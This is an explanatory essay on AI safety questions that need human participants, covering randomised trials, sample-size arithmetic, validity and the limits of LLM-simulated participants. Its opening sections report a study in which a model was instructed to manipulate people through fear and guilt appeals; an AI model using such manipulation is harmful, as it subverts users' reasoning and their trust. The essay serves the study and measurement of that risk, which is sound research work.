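# AI Safety Questions That Depend on How Real People Respond

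## What these studies measure and how they are run

Much AI safety research examines an AI system by itself, testing what it will write, which tasks it can finish, and whether it refuses dangerous requests. Other safety questions concern how the system affects the people who use it. One example is manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or undermining their reasoning. Researchers can identify manipulative sentences by reading a chatbot's output, but to learn whether those sentences changed anyone's mind, they have to study the people who read them.

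A model can use manipulative tactics more often without detectably changing more people's views. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue with people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, and others to a version with the same hidden goal of winning them over but no instruction to manipulate. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions swayed people more than a set of one-sided information cards did, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two versions in how many people changed their views.

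A human-response question is a safety question whose answer depends on what real people believe, do or feel after using an AI system. These questions fall into four main families. Research on persuasion and manipulation tests whether a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe or choose, and how. Research on overreliance tests whether people accept the system's output when it is wrong and they would have done better to use their own judgement or check it. Research on weapons measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than people without it; here the tasks are steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Research on psychological harm examines whether using the system leaves people lonelier, more dependent or more unwell.

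### The randomised trial

All four families share the problem that nobody can observe the same person both using a chatbot and not using it at the same time. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute because the two groups already differ. For example, people who confide in a chatbot every night may have been lonely before they started using it.

A randomised trial assigns each participant at random to a treatment group, which uses the AI system, or a control group, which does not. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is the average effect of the treatment. A small average effect may come from a slight change in everyone or a large change in a few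 people.

Akbulut and colleagues' policy task is a typical example. Each participant first rated a policy from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards arguing for one side, while the others chatted with one of the two versions of the model for at least five exchanges. Everyone then rated the policy again. The researchers also offered participants a petition to sign and a chance to donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a non-profit that shared their view. The task measured two kinds of belief change (a stronger view or a switch to the other side) and two actions (signing and donating). The full trial, which included similar tasks on investments and nutritional supplements, had 10,101 participants.

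The average effect depends on what the control group is given. In this trial the control group read cards with biased material, so the effect is the difference between a persuasive chatbot and persuasive text. Comparing the chatbot with no persuasion at all would have measured its total effect. The cards were unusually effective in the health task, where the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, which may partly explain why the chatbot looked weaker there.

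Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what was randomly assigned. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. The study didn't assign those appeals at random, so this finding doesn't show that they backfire. Stubborn participants may have led the model to use more of them.

The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look striking by chance. Akbulut and colleagues ran 24 main tests across their three topics. The customary threshold lets through one false alarm in twenty when there is no real effect, so 24 such tests would produce about one. The researchers applied a correction that makes each test stricter. The other common protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish which outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it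 before they collect data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards.

An ethics board normally reviews the plan for a study, and participants agree to take part. The board for this trial was an internal committee at Google DeepMind with independent academic chairs. The non-profits and supplements were invented, so participants could not know everything in advance. At the end they watched a video that explained the deception and took a compulsory quiz on it. Ethics also limits what a trial can find out. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", and no ethical experiment can set out to cause that. Researchers have to use a proxy, which is a cheaper, faster or safer measurement used in place of the human outcome of interest. This trial used a safer one, measuring whether participants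 gave away part of a three-dollar bonus instead of whether they could be talked out of their savings.

### Three kinds of validity

How far a proxy like that can be trusted depends on construct validity, which is whether what a study handles and measures matches the idea it is meant to capture. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation, but their outcomes count everyone who was persuaded, including by a sound argument, so they call the measure "persuasive efficacy". In weapons research, a study has to pick a particular route to the harmful result, as one of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out. If AI gives no uplift on that route, it may still give some on routes nobody tested.

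Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the difference within the study. Participants told to work without AI can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug. Every participant who does this shrinks the measured effect. The treatment can also change during the study. One practitioner described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, which would spoil a three-month study if the researchers did not notice. Researchers also cannot easily hide from participants whether they are talking to an AI system, as a drug trial hides who got the pill, so some of the measured effect may come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

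A trial can pass both tests and still lack external validity, which means that the effect doesn't carry over to other people, settings or times. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with Britain and with the United States on each outcome, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. Effects can also change over time because people get better at using AI. A group that gains nothing from a chatbot today might gain a lot after six months of practice with it, so today's result could be a poor basis for deciding whether to release it.

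### How many people a trial needs

Small trials can miss real effects. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* gives the example of a study of children's vocabulary with ten families in each group. Earlier research suggested that the effect was real, but the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing) was 0.23, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The study had low power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

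Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offered a rule for estimating the necessary size, easy enough to memorise:

$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group, $s^2$ is the variance of the outcome (the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ), and $d$ is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. The rule assumes the 0.05 cut-off and 80% power.

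The 16 comes from the following calculation. The difference between two group averages has a standard error, its typical chance fluctuation, of $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$. The observed difference must be at least about 2 standard errors to pass the cut-off. For it to pass four times in five, the true effect $d$ must be 0.84 standard errors above that, or 2.84 in total. Squaring both sides gives $d^2 \approx 16s^2/n$, which rearranges to the rule $n \approx 16s^2/d^2$.

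To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs 16 / 0.01, or 1,600, people in each group, which makes 3,200 for two groups. On a 0-to-100 belief scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that effect is a shift of 2.5 points. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, detecting a rise from 45% to 50% also takes about 1,600 people per group. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or 6,400 per group.

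Many existing studies are far smaller. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or larger. By contrast, the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Comparing many models requires many groups, and this sample is large enough for 48 groups of 1,600.

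The rule also limits what can be concluded from the contrast between 30.3% and 8.8%. If Akbulut and colleagues divided their participants evenly among the three topics, each version of the model talked with about 1,100 people about policy. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect a gap of about six percentage points in an outcome that roughly half of people show. A gap in how many people switched sides would have to be larger to be detected, because only people who began on the opposite side could switch. The extra manipulation evidently did not have a dramatic effect, but the study could easily have missed an advantage of two or three points.

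### Five ways of measuring influence

Trials on this scale are expensive, and most evaluations of AI influence use cheaper methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defines influence broadly as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Gausen's talk about the institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, lists five methods in order of increasing complexity and cost.

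1. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model complies with requests to influence someone. No person takes part.
2. Automated conversations pair the model with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of a whole conversation. Researchers can watch manipulative behaviour emerge over many turns, again without a person.
3. In expert red teaming, specialists try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. People do take part, but what the researchers are after is the model's conduct, and a specialist hunting for faults does not react as an ordinary user would.
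4. Usage monitoring examines chat logs after release. It observes real people in ordinary life, though only through what they type, and it has no control group.
5. Randomised trials observe people under controlled conditions and compare them with a control group.

Only usage monitoring and randomised trials observe the people whose responses are being studied, and only trials are designed to show what caused those responses. According to Gausen, the first two methods are the most common because researchers can run them regularly. Their weakness is that influence also depends on who the user is, how long the exposure lasts and where the system is deployed. Simulated users may also distort the model's responses. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in synthetic dialogues than in dialogues with real participants.

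Tests that examine only a model's output are still useful. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage if the attempt succeeds. Output alone is good evidence of the attempt, and a developer can collect it before release. In this trial, however, attempts and outcomes did not consistently rise and fall together, so output was not a reliable proxy for outcome harm.

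### Why automation makes this pressing

AI now does much of the coding and analysis in research, and its share is rising fast. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an estimate of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model Claude does. Yang reports in *Claude Already “Leads” 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work*, an article in Chinese, that Claude "led" about 26% of that work by August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude did not yet do any of the measured work fully autonomously.

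Using AI to speed up researchers' work does not make participants read, decide or grow attached to a chatbot any faster. A hypothetical ten-week study might spend seven weeks on design, programming and analysis and three on sessions with participants. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the study takes 3.7 weeks, and the sessions go from 30% of the total to 81%.

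## The argument that simulated participants cannot settle the question

If people are the slow part of a study, an obvious way to speed it up is to replace them with simulated participants, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a study participant would. The researcher gives the model a description of a person (say, a 45-year-old nurse who distrusts politicians), along with the material and questions a real participant would get. The model replies almost at once, and a thousand more replies cost very little. If these replies could stand in for human ones, AI would shorten the study sessions as well as the work before and after them.

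The case against this has four steps:

1. The study's target is an average effect over a population of people, such as how far a conversation with a chatbot shifts their views on a policy.
2. A simulation gives that effect plus an error.
3. Researchers can learn the size of the error only from human data on the same question.
4. Those are the data that the simulation was going to replace.

The simulation gives $\tau + b$, where $\tau$ is the true effect and $b$ is the bias. In a randomised trial, $b$ is the difference between the errors in the two groups. If simulated participants rate every policy ten points too high, with or without the chatbot, the ten points cancel when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. But if simulated participants are too easy to persuade, the estimated effect is too large. For example, if a chatbot moves real people by 2.5 points and simulated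 people by 4.5, the estimate is nearly double the true effect.

The argument developed in a dispute over whether language models could replace human subjects in moral psychology. Long, Laskowski and colleagues (2024) answered in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are "in various ways indispensable". Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) summarise the reasoning in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*: even if a model matched people in almost every case, researchers would still have to check it against human data because of the remaining doubt, and then they might as well use the human data.

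This argument combines three claims that need separate tests. The conceptual claim is that a simulated response is a prediction about people, not an observation of them. The statistical claim is that adding simulated participants does not reduce an unknown bias. The practical claim is that safety questions concern new models, unusual users and long exposure, and that a simulator's past successes are the least reliable guide to its accuracy in these cases.

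### Predictions and observations

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, discusses asking a chatbot to complete the sentence "Mao Zedong was...". The model returns a likely continuation based on its training text, and a model trained on different text would return a different one. Lin argues that the model has no opinion of Mao. By the same reasoning, a simulated participant's rating of a policy is an estimate of what somebody would say rather than a real person's response.

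Philosophers of science were arguing about whether models can replace experiments before language models existed. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares economists' laboratory experiments with their mathematical models. A model can surprise the economist who built it, but the economist can always trace the surprise back to something in the model. An experiment can also confound economists by producing behaviour that no existing theory explains. One example is preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Such patterns can look like flaws in the experiment until they persist through enough changes to its design.

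Morgan's contrast fits language models imperfectly. Nobody wrote down the assumptions inside one, so it may well contain regularities about people that no researcher has noticed. Roush's (2017) argument in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* avoids this difficulty. Roush compares an experiment with a simulation whose makers have the same background knowledge, and finds the experiment superior whenever the answer depends on something that neither group knows. Geiger and Marsden did not know that atoms have a nucleus when they fired alpha particles at gold foil, but the foil contained real atoms, so the nucleus deflected the particles anyway. Someone simulating the experiment at the time would have had to put something in the nucleus's place, by guessing or by borrowing from earlier experiments.

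Researchers can test a chatbot on real people without knowing why flattery works on some and annoys others, because whatever causes those reactions is already present in the participants. A simulated participant needs a substitute for that cause, and however the model acquired it, researchers cannot tell whether it is right without consulting people.

Roush does not apply the claim to simulations that help researchers find hypotheses or choose between designs. Roush also accepts that where existing knowledge is good enough to compute the answer, the only advantage of running an experiment is to check whether the knowledge really is that good. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, goes further and denies that the labels "experiment" and "simulation" settle anything by themselves. Parke's example is a long-running experiment on twelve populations of *E. coli*.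 Biologists have used it to draw conclusions about mutation rates in similar bacteria, and also about bursts of evolutionary change in the fossil record, which is a much larger extrapolation from the same experiment. But Parke accepts that where background knowledge is limited, as with a new combination of drugs, human volunteers are a better guide than a computer model of the body.

People's response to a new chatbot looks much more like the new drugs than like a well-understood system. The conceptual version is therefore right that, for now, we should believe a sound trial over a simulation that disagrees with it. It does not show that the simulation is worthless. A weather forecast is not an observation of tomorrow's rain either, but people sensibly trust it because forecasters have compared thousands of earlier forecasts with the weather that followed.

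### Why more simulated participants do not help

A human sample has random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A simulated sample has random error and bias, and only the random error shrinks. For $k$ simulated responses with variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) illustrate the problem in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* with a yes-or-no outcome whose true rate is 40% among people and 60% among simulated respondents. They use the simulated average to build a confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true value with a set probability, such as 95%. With six responses or fewer, the interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 responses, it is too narrow to include the true rate among people. With 10,000, it would run from about 59% to 61%, a narrow range centered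 20 points above that rate.

In this example $b$ is 0.2, so the expected squared error cannot fall below $b^2$, or 0.04, however many simulated responses are collected. The variance of the human answers is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so a random sample of six people has an expected squared error of 0.24 / 6, which is also 0.04. Even an unlimited number of simulated respondents would therefore give an estimate no more accurate than one from six randomly chosen people.

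Huang and colleagues also offer a partial solution, which shows that step 3 of the argument is too strong. If researchers have human answers to many similar earlier questions, they can simulate those questions too and find how many simulated responses they can use before the interval misses the human answer too often. They then use that number for the new question. The worse the simulator did on the earlier questions, the wider the interval, and researchers don't have to collect human data on the new question.

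This method guarantees that its intervals will contain the truth about as often as they should across the whole family of questions, but any particular interval may miss without any sign that it has. The guarantee holds only if the new question belongs to the family. For any single question, the statistical version of the argument still stands, because the bias is unknown and more simulation will not reveal it.

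### New models, unusual users, long exposure

Safety questions often fail that test of similarity. Schröder and colleagues point out that a simulator is useful only if it behaves like people in a novel set-up, since "otherwise, why run the study?" But a model trained on old text is least dependable in new situations. They tested this by changing a few words in 30 moral scenarios. People judged it clearly wrong to cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him", and GPT-4o-mini agreed. When one letter changed, so that the purpose was "to shave him", the average human rating rose from −2.94 to slightly above zero, while the model's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well notice the difference. The worry about novelty remains, because a better model may still fail in the next new situation.

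Simulated participants may be easier to manipulate than real people, because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this training may explain why GPT-4 was more trusting than people in trust games and, unlike people, obeyed crude attempts to manipulate it, such as the instruction "you need to trust the other player". Almost any persuader would look dangerous if tested on simulated participants like that.

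Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users could reproduce the results of a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the matter up. The most accurate simulated users misjudged the differences in reliance between subjects such as mathematics and law by an average of 8.3 percentage points, whereas assuming no differences would have produced an error of 4.6. The simulations used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is evidence about those models on one task and doesn't establish a limit on simulation in general.

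Unusual users are harder to simulate because models are trained on less text by people like them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real ones in four countries and found the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulated users were too similar to one another, more cooperative than real people, and less likely to object when a conversation went wrong. These errors may be tolerable when testing a shop assistant. But psychological harm may fall mainly on a small number of vulnerable people, and a set of similar, cooperative simulated users is likely to leave them out.

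The effects of long exposure are even harder to study with simulated participants. A simulator's success at predicting one-off survey answers is weak evidence that it can predict what three months of nightly conversations with a chatbot do to someone. To check those predictions, researchers need people who have had such conversations for that long, and the developer may have replaced the chatbot by the time the check is complete.

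### Trusting a simulator and correcting one

Researchers who use simulated participants usually collect or borrow some human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using that data, which support very different conclusions.

Hullman and colleagues describe an approach they call "validate-then-simulate", in which a researcher shows that a model reproduces human results in one setting and then trusts it in a related setting that has none. For instance, researchers have found that models play trust games somewhat as people do, and concluded that models can be used to study human trust more broadly. Hullman and colleagues call the approach heuristic because it relies on resemblance and has no statistical guarantee.

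They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to give two conditions under which the substitution would be sound. One is that the model's training data includes neither the studies used to test it nor those to which the researcher wants to generalise. If the model has seen the test studies, it may be reproducing their results from memory, and it may match new studies less well. This is hard to rule out, because the largest models tend to imitate people best and their developers seldom publish the training data. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on studies newer than the model, but few do. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons of models with human subjects, and only three tested the simulator on new or unpublished data.

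The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the analysis compares. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a trial, the condition means that the errors are equal in the treatment and control groups, so $b$ is zero. A researcher would have to know the human effect to confirm this, and Hullman and colleagues remark that anyone confident of that effect would no longer need the simulation.

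Researchers can defend a narrower claim about a simulator's accuracy if they can list every scenario of interest in advance, such as every combination of stakes and players in a game. They can draw some scenarios at random, collect human answers to those, and estimate how accurate the simulator is across the whole list. This works even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. It helps much less with open-ended conversations, because nobody can list them all.

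The alternative is statistical calibration, in which the researcher runs the study with a group of people, has the model predict those same people's answers, and measures the gap. The researcher then combines the human answers with a much larger set of predictions and uses the gap to correct for the model's bias. In large samples, the estimate centres on the human value even if the model predicts poorly, though a poor model adds little precision. The method assumes that the real and simulated participants represent the same population, that the model did not train on the study's data, and that the human group is large enough to measure the gap reliably.

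When these assumptions hold, calibration can support a confirmatory conclusion, one about a hypothesis the researcher stated beforehand. Hullman and colleagues reserve heuristic validation for exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses worth testing. Calibration still depends on human data from the same question, so it doesn't refute the four-step argument. It reduces the number of people a study needs, but so far only slightly. Hullman and colleagues report gains equivalent to about 13 or 14% more participants.

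*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends a more ambitious mix of the two approaches, in which researchers calibrate a model on people, test whether its estimates are close enough to theirs, and then rely mostly on simulation. But its guidance on testing whether two conditions are equivalent makes an exception for "safety-critical claims without independent human validation". A developer's claim that a new model is no more manipulative than the last one is of that kind.

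### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues grant many of the objections. They list five problems: simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, too often say what the user wants to hear, may reach humanlike answers by nonhuman processes, and may fail in unfamiliar contexts. They argue that researchers can make progress on all five. Most studies have used only a fraction of the available techniques, such as giving the model a long interview with the person it will imitate, yet the results are often good. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments better than laypeople did. Anthis and colleagues expect better models to bring further gains, including on unfamiliar questions, as the training data covers a wider range of behaviour.

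They conclude that simulations already suit pilot studies, which researchers use to find faults in a design and estimate the likely effect, and exploratory studies, which they use to find ideas. Mistakes at that stage do little harm if a human study follows. They think complete studies without people may become possible later, including studies that nobody could run on people.

None of the three versions of the argument counts against all simulated pilots, and some pilots need little from the simulator. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read the simulated participants' reasoning to see whether different groups would understand a question differently, so they can fix the question before real people answer it. Using a pilot to estimate an effect is riskier. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models recovered the direction of a human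 effect while others exaggerated or distorted its size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, warns that inflated pilot results lead to human studies that are too small. By Lehr's rule, a researcher whose simulated pilot suggests an effect of 0.2 standard deviations will recruit 400 people per group. If the true effect is 0.1, the study needs 1,600 per group, and with 400 it has only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect. The researcher might then miss a real effect and report that the chatbot had no significant effect.

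A second reply is that every trial is itself a proxy for ordinary life, as Akbulut and colleagues' donation task was. Morgan concedes that laboratory behaviour may be "over-tamed". If an unknown error disqualifies a simulation, it seems to disqualify the trial as well. But a simulation adds its own error to the trial's. If a trial differs from ordinary life by $g$, and a simulation differs from that trial by $b$, then the simulation differs from ordinary life by $g + b$. Running the trial removes $b$. The two errors could cancel, but nobody could know that without evidence from ordinary life.

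The reply is persuasive where the available trial is very poor or no trial is possible. Roush accepts that for some questions, such as those about black holes, the best simulation is better than any experiment scientists can perform. Questions about severe psychological harm may be similar, because no ethical trial can set out to cause it. In such cases the last step of the argument fails, because there is no feasible human trial for the simulation to replace. The simulation may then be the best guide to a decision, but its error is still unknown, so it does not settle the question.

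The most promising reply is that researchers can test a simulator's predictions and rely on it if they prove accurate. Anthis and colleagues urge researchers to preregister their simulated predictions, ideally alongside forecasts by human experts, and say that only "rigorous empirical testing" can show how much the method can do. The practical version of the argument is open to this reply because it is a claim about how well simulators transfer today, which could become false. If a simulator had correctly predicted how people responded to a dozen successive chatbots, researchers could reasonably rely on it for a minor update used by the same sort of people. But testing those predictions would take a dozen human trials, and a chatbot that behaved in a new way or attracted different users would require another.

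## How closely simulated participants match real ones

Researchers have compared simulated participants with real ones on survey questions, experiments and whole conversations. Language models often predict correctly which of several messages will affect people most. They are much less reliable at predicting how large the effect will be, and they predict individuals' responses poorly.

### Making a simulated participant

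The simplest method is a bare prompt, which gives the model a question and no information about who is answering. Researchers can add a demographic profile that specifies age, sex, education, income and party, for example. They usually write hundreds of profiles that match the population's demographic proportions, collect one answer for each, and analyse the answers like survey responses.

Other methods start with data from real people. Stanford's *AI and Behavioral Science*, a page of research summaries, describes how Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had a model imitate each person based on their interview. A "digital twin" also imitates a particular person, but usually from their earlier answers to surveys and tests. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*,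 Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predicted spread of answers came 36% closer to the human one.

Demographic profiles are popular because they are easy to write, but they contain little information about a person's opinions. Two 45-year-old nurses, for example, may disagree about nearly everything. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a finding by Venkit and colleagues that demographic attributes explain only about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond.

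### Average answers and spread

A simulation can match real people in several respects. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) distinguishes between matching particular individuals' answers, the overall distribution of answers, the answers of different subgroups, and how answers to different questions are related. In an experiment, a simulation can also match the treatment effect. A match in one respect is weak evidence of a match in another.

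Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy and 40% oppose it. If the model gives every simulated person with that profile the most likely answer, all of them will support the policy. The simulation then correctly identifies the more popular side but overstates its support by 40 percentage points.

Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found similar errors in 2026. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they asked a politically representative sample of 996 Americans about politics and consumer preferences, and an AI system also interviewed participants. The researchers then tried to reproduce the answers, first with no information about the participants, then with their demographic profiles, and finally with both the profiles and the word-for-word interviews.

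Simulating people one by one from demographic profiles produced roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model how the whole group would answer. The simulated people clustered on stereotyped answers. Using the interviews halved this loss of variety, but the result was still worse than asking about the whole group, which required no information about individuals. Asking each simulated person for probabilities instead of a single answer helped more, cutting the error by 35 to 48%. A simulated nurse, for example, might be 60% likely to support the policy and 40% likely to oppose it. Reweighting the results to match the population did not remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second sample of real people. The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution was among the best at identifying the most popular answer.

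*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that asking a model for the distribution of answers matches human results better than asking for one answer per simulated person. On a measure of distance between distributions, where zero means identical, asking for single answers gave 0.056 to 0.090, while asking for the distribution gave 0.011 to 0.023, which is very close to the human result. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports two other remedies from work by Meister and colleagues. One is to ask the model to write out the answers of 30 people. The other is to show it how the group answered a related question, such as one on drunk driving when the new question is about the morality of drinking.

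Simulated participants can match the overall distribution of real answers and still get details wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models' answers to 52 questions about attitudes with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey. The simulated people's opinions fitted together much more tightly than real people's do, with too few people whose view on one issue was a poor guide to their view on another.

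### Treatment effects

Most safety questions in human trials are about treatment effects, and a simulator can get those wrong even when its averages are accurate. Suppose a chatbot raises people's average support for a policy from 50 to 52.5, but in the simulation average support falls from 51 to 50. Both simulated averages are within 2.5 points of the real ones, but the simulated effect has the wrong sign. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

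The strongest evidence for simulation comes from a direct test of whether it can predict the effects found in experiments. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with almost 120,000 participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others did not, and everyone then answered questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same materials along with profiles of imaginary participants, and calculated the predicted effects from its answers.

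An early version of the paper, which Stanford summarises, covered 476 effects and found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects the model predicted and the actual ones. (A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The model did at least as well as human forecasters. Memory of published results cannot explain the high correlation, because it was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, also found that correlations stayed high for studies that became public only after the model's training ended.

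The predicted sizes of the effects were less accurate. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Halving every prediction would roughly correct the exaggeration on average, but with a correlation of 0.85, single predictions could still be far off. If actual effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, even the best straight-line correction would leave a typical error of about 2.6 points. Some of that error would come from sampling in the human results, but it is about as large as the 2.5-point shift that, by Lehr's rule, takes 3,200 people to detect.

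A correlation across 70 experiments on different topics may also overstate the model's accuracy, because people are much easier to influence on some topics than on others. Ranking similar treatments within one experiment is harder. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested this, using megastudies, which are large trials that compare many treatments side by side. The correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. When a developer tests whether a new version of a chatbot is more manipulative than the last, the comparison is more like those in a megastudy, with small differences between similar treatments.

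Bickley also reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging helps when the two make different mistakes. If the true effect is 4 points, and the model predicts 7 while people predict 2, the average of 4.5 is closer than either forecast. So a simulation can improve an expert's guess even when it is no more accurate than the expert.

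Other tests give similar results for the direction of effects and worse ones for detail. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as the participant's age. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* found that these patterns varied from model to model. Safety researchers often need to predict interactions, since a chatbot that is harmless on average may still harm teenagers. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recovered the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, including some in which people decided in groups. They recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on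 people.

Nearly all these experiments measured what people said just after reading something. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used trials of efforts to raise vaccination, where the outcome was whether people got vaccinated, and the models' predictions were far less accurate. Models used as released, and models fine-tuned on a general collection of data, misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted treatment effects varied erratically in sign and size. Models fine-tuned on pilot data predicted individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. Adding those predictions to the human data improved precision by up to 15%, but logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes very little computation, did about as well using the same attitude questions, so the language model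 added little to what participants' answers already provided.

### Why good forecasts of effects can go with poor forecasts of people

Suppose three messages raise average support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and a simulator predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is a perfect 1, because doubling every number does not change a correlation. Now take four people who read the second message, each with a simulated counterpart:

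| | Real rating | Simulated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 57 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 47 |
| Person 3 | 60 | 47 |
| Person 4 | 80 | 57 |
| Average of the four | 50 | 52 |
| Average without the message | 46 | 44 |
| Effect of the message | 4 | 8 |

The average simulated and real reader ratings are only 2 points apart, but individual simulated ratings miss the real ones by 20 points on average, and the correlation between them is zero. Averaging removes the differences between people, so a simulator can rank messages perfectly without any information about who will like them. Such a simulator could help a researcher choose a message to test, but it could not identify the readers whom the message might harm.

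*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes distortions in digital twins, which are simulated versions of real people, made from a public dataset. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main figures. Researchers at Columbia Business School gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including personality tests, cognitive tests and financial decisions. The people and their twins then answered 164 new questions on subjects such as fake news and job applications.

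The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers therefore came from general knowledge of how people respond. The correlation between the twins' and people's answers measures how well the twins captured differences between individuals. It was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, compared with 0.145 for the demographic model.

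Some of the twins' errors would matter a lot in research on AI. Their answers showed more trust in people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did. They were also more rational on questions with logical traps, and they understated how much time people spend on TikTok. A researcher who used the twins to study overreliance or compulsive use might well underestimate both.

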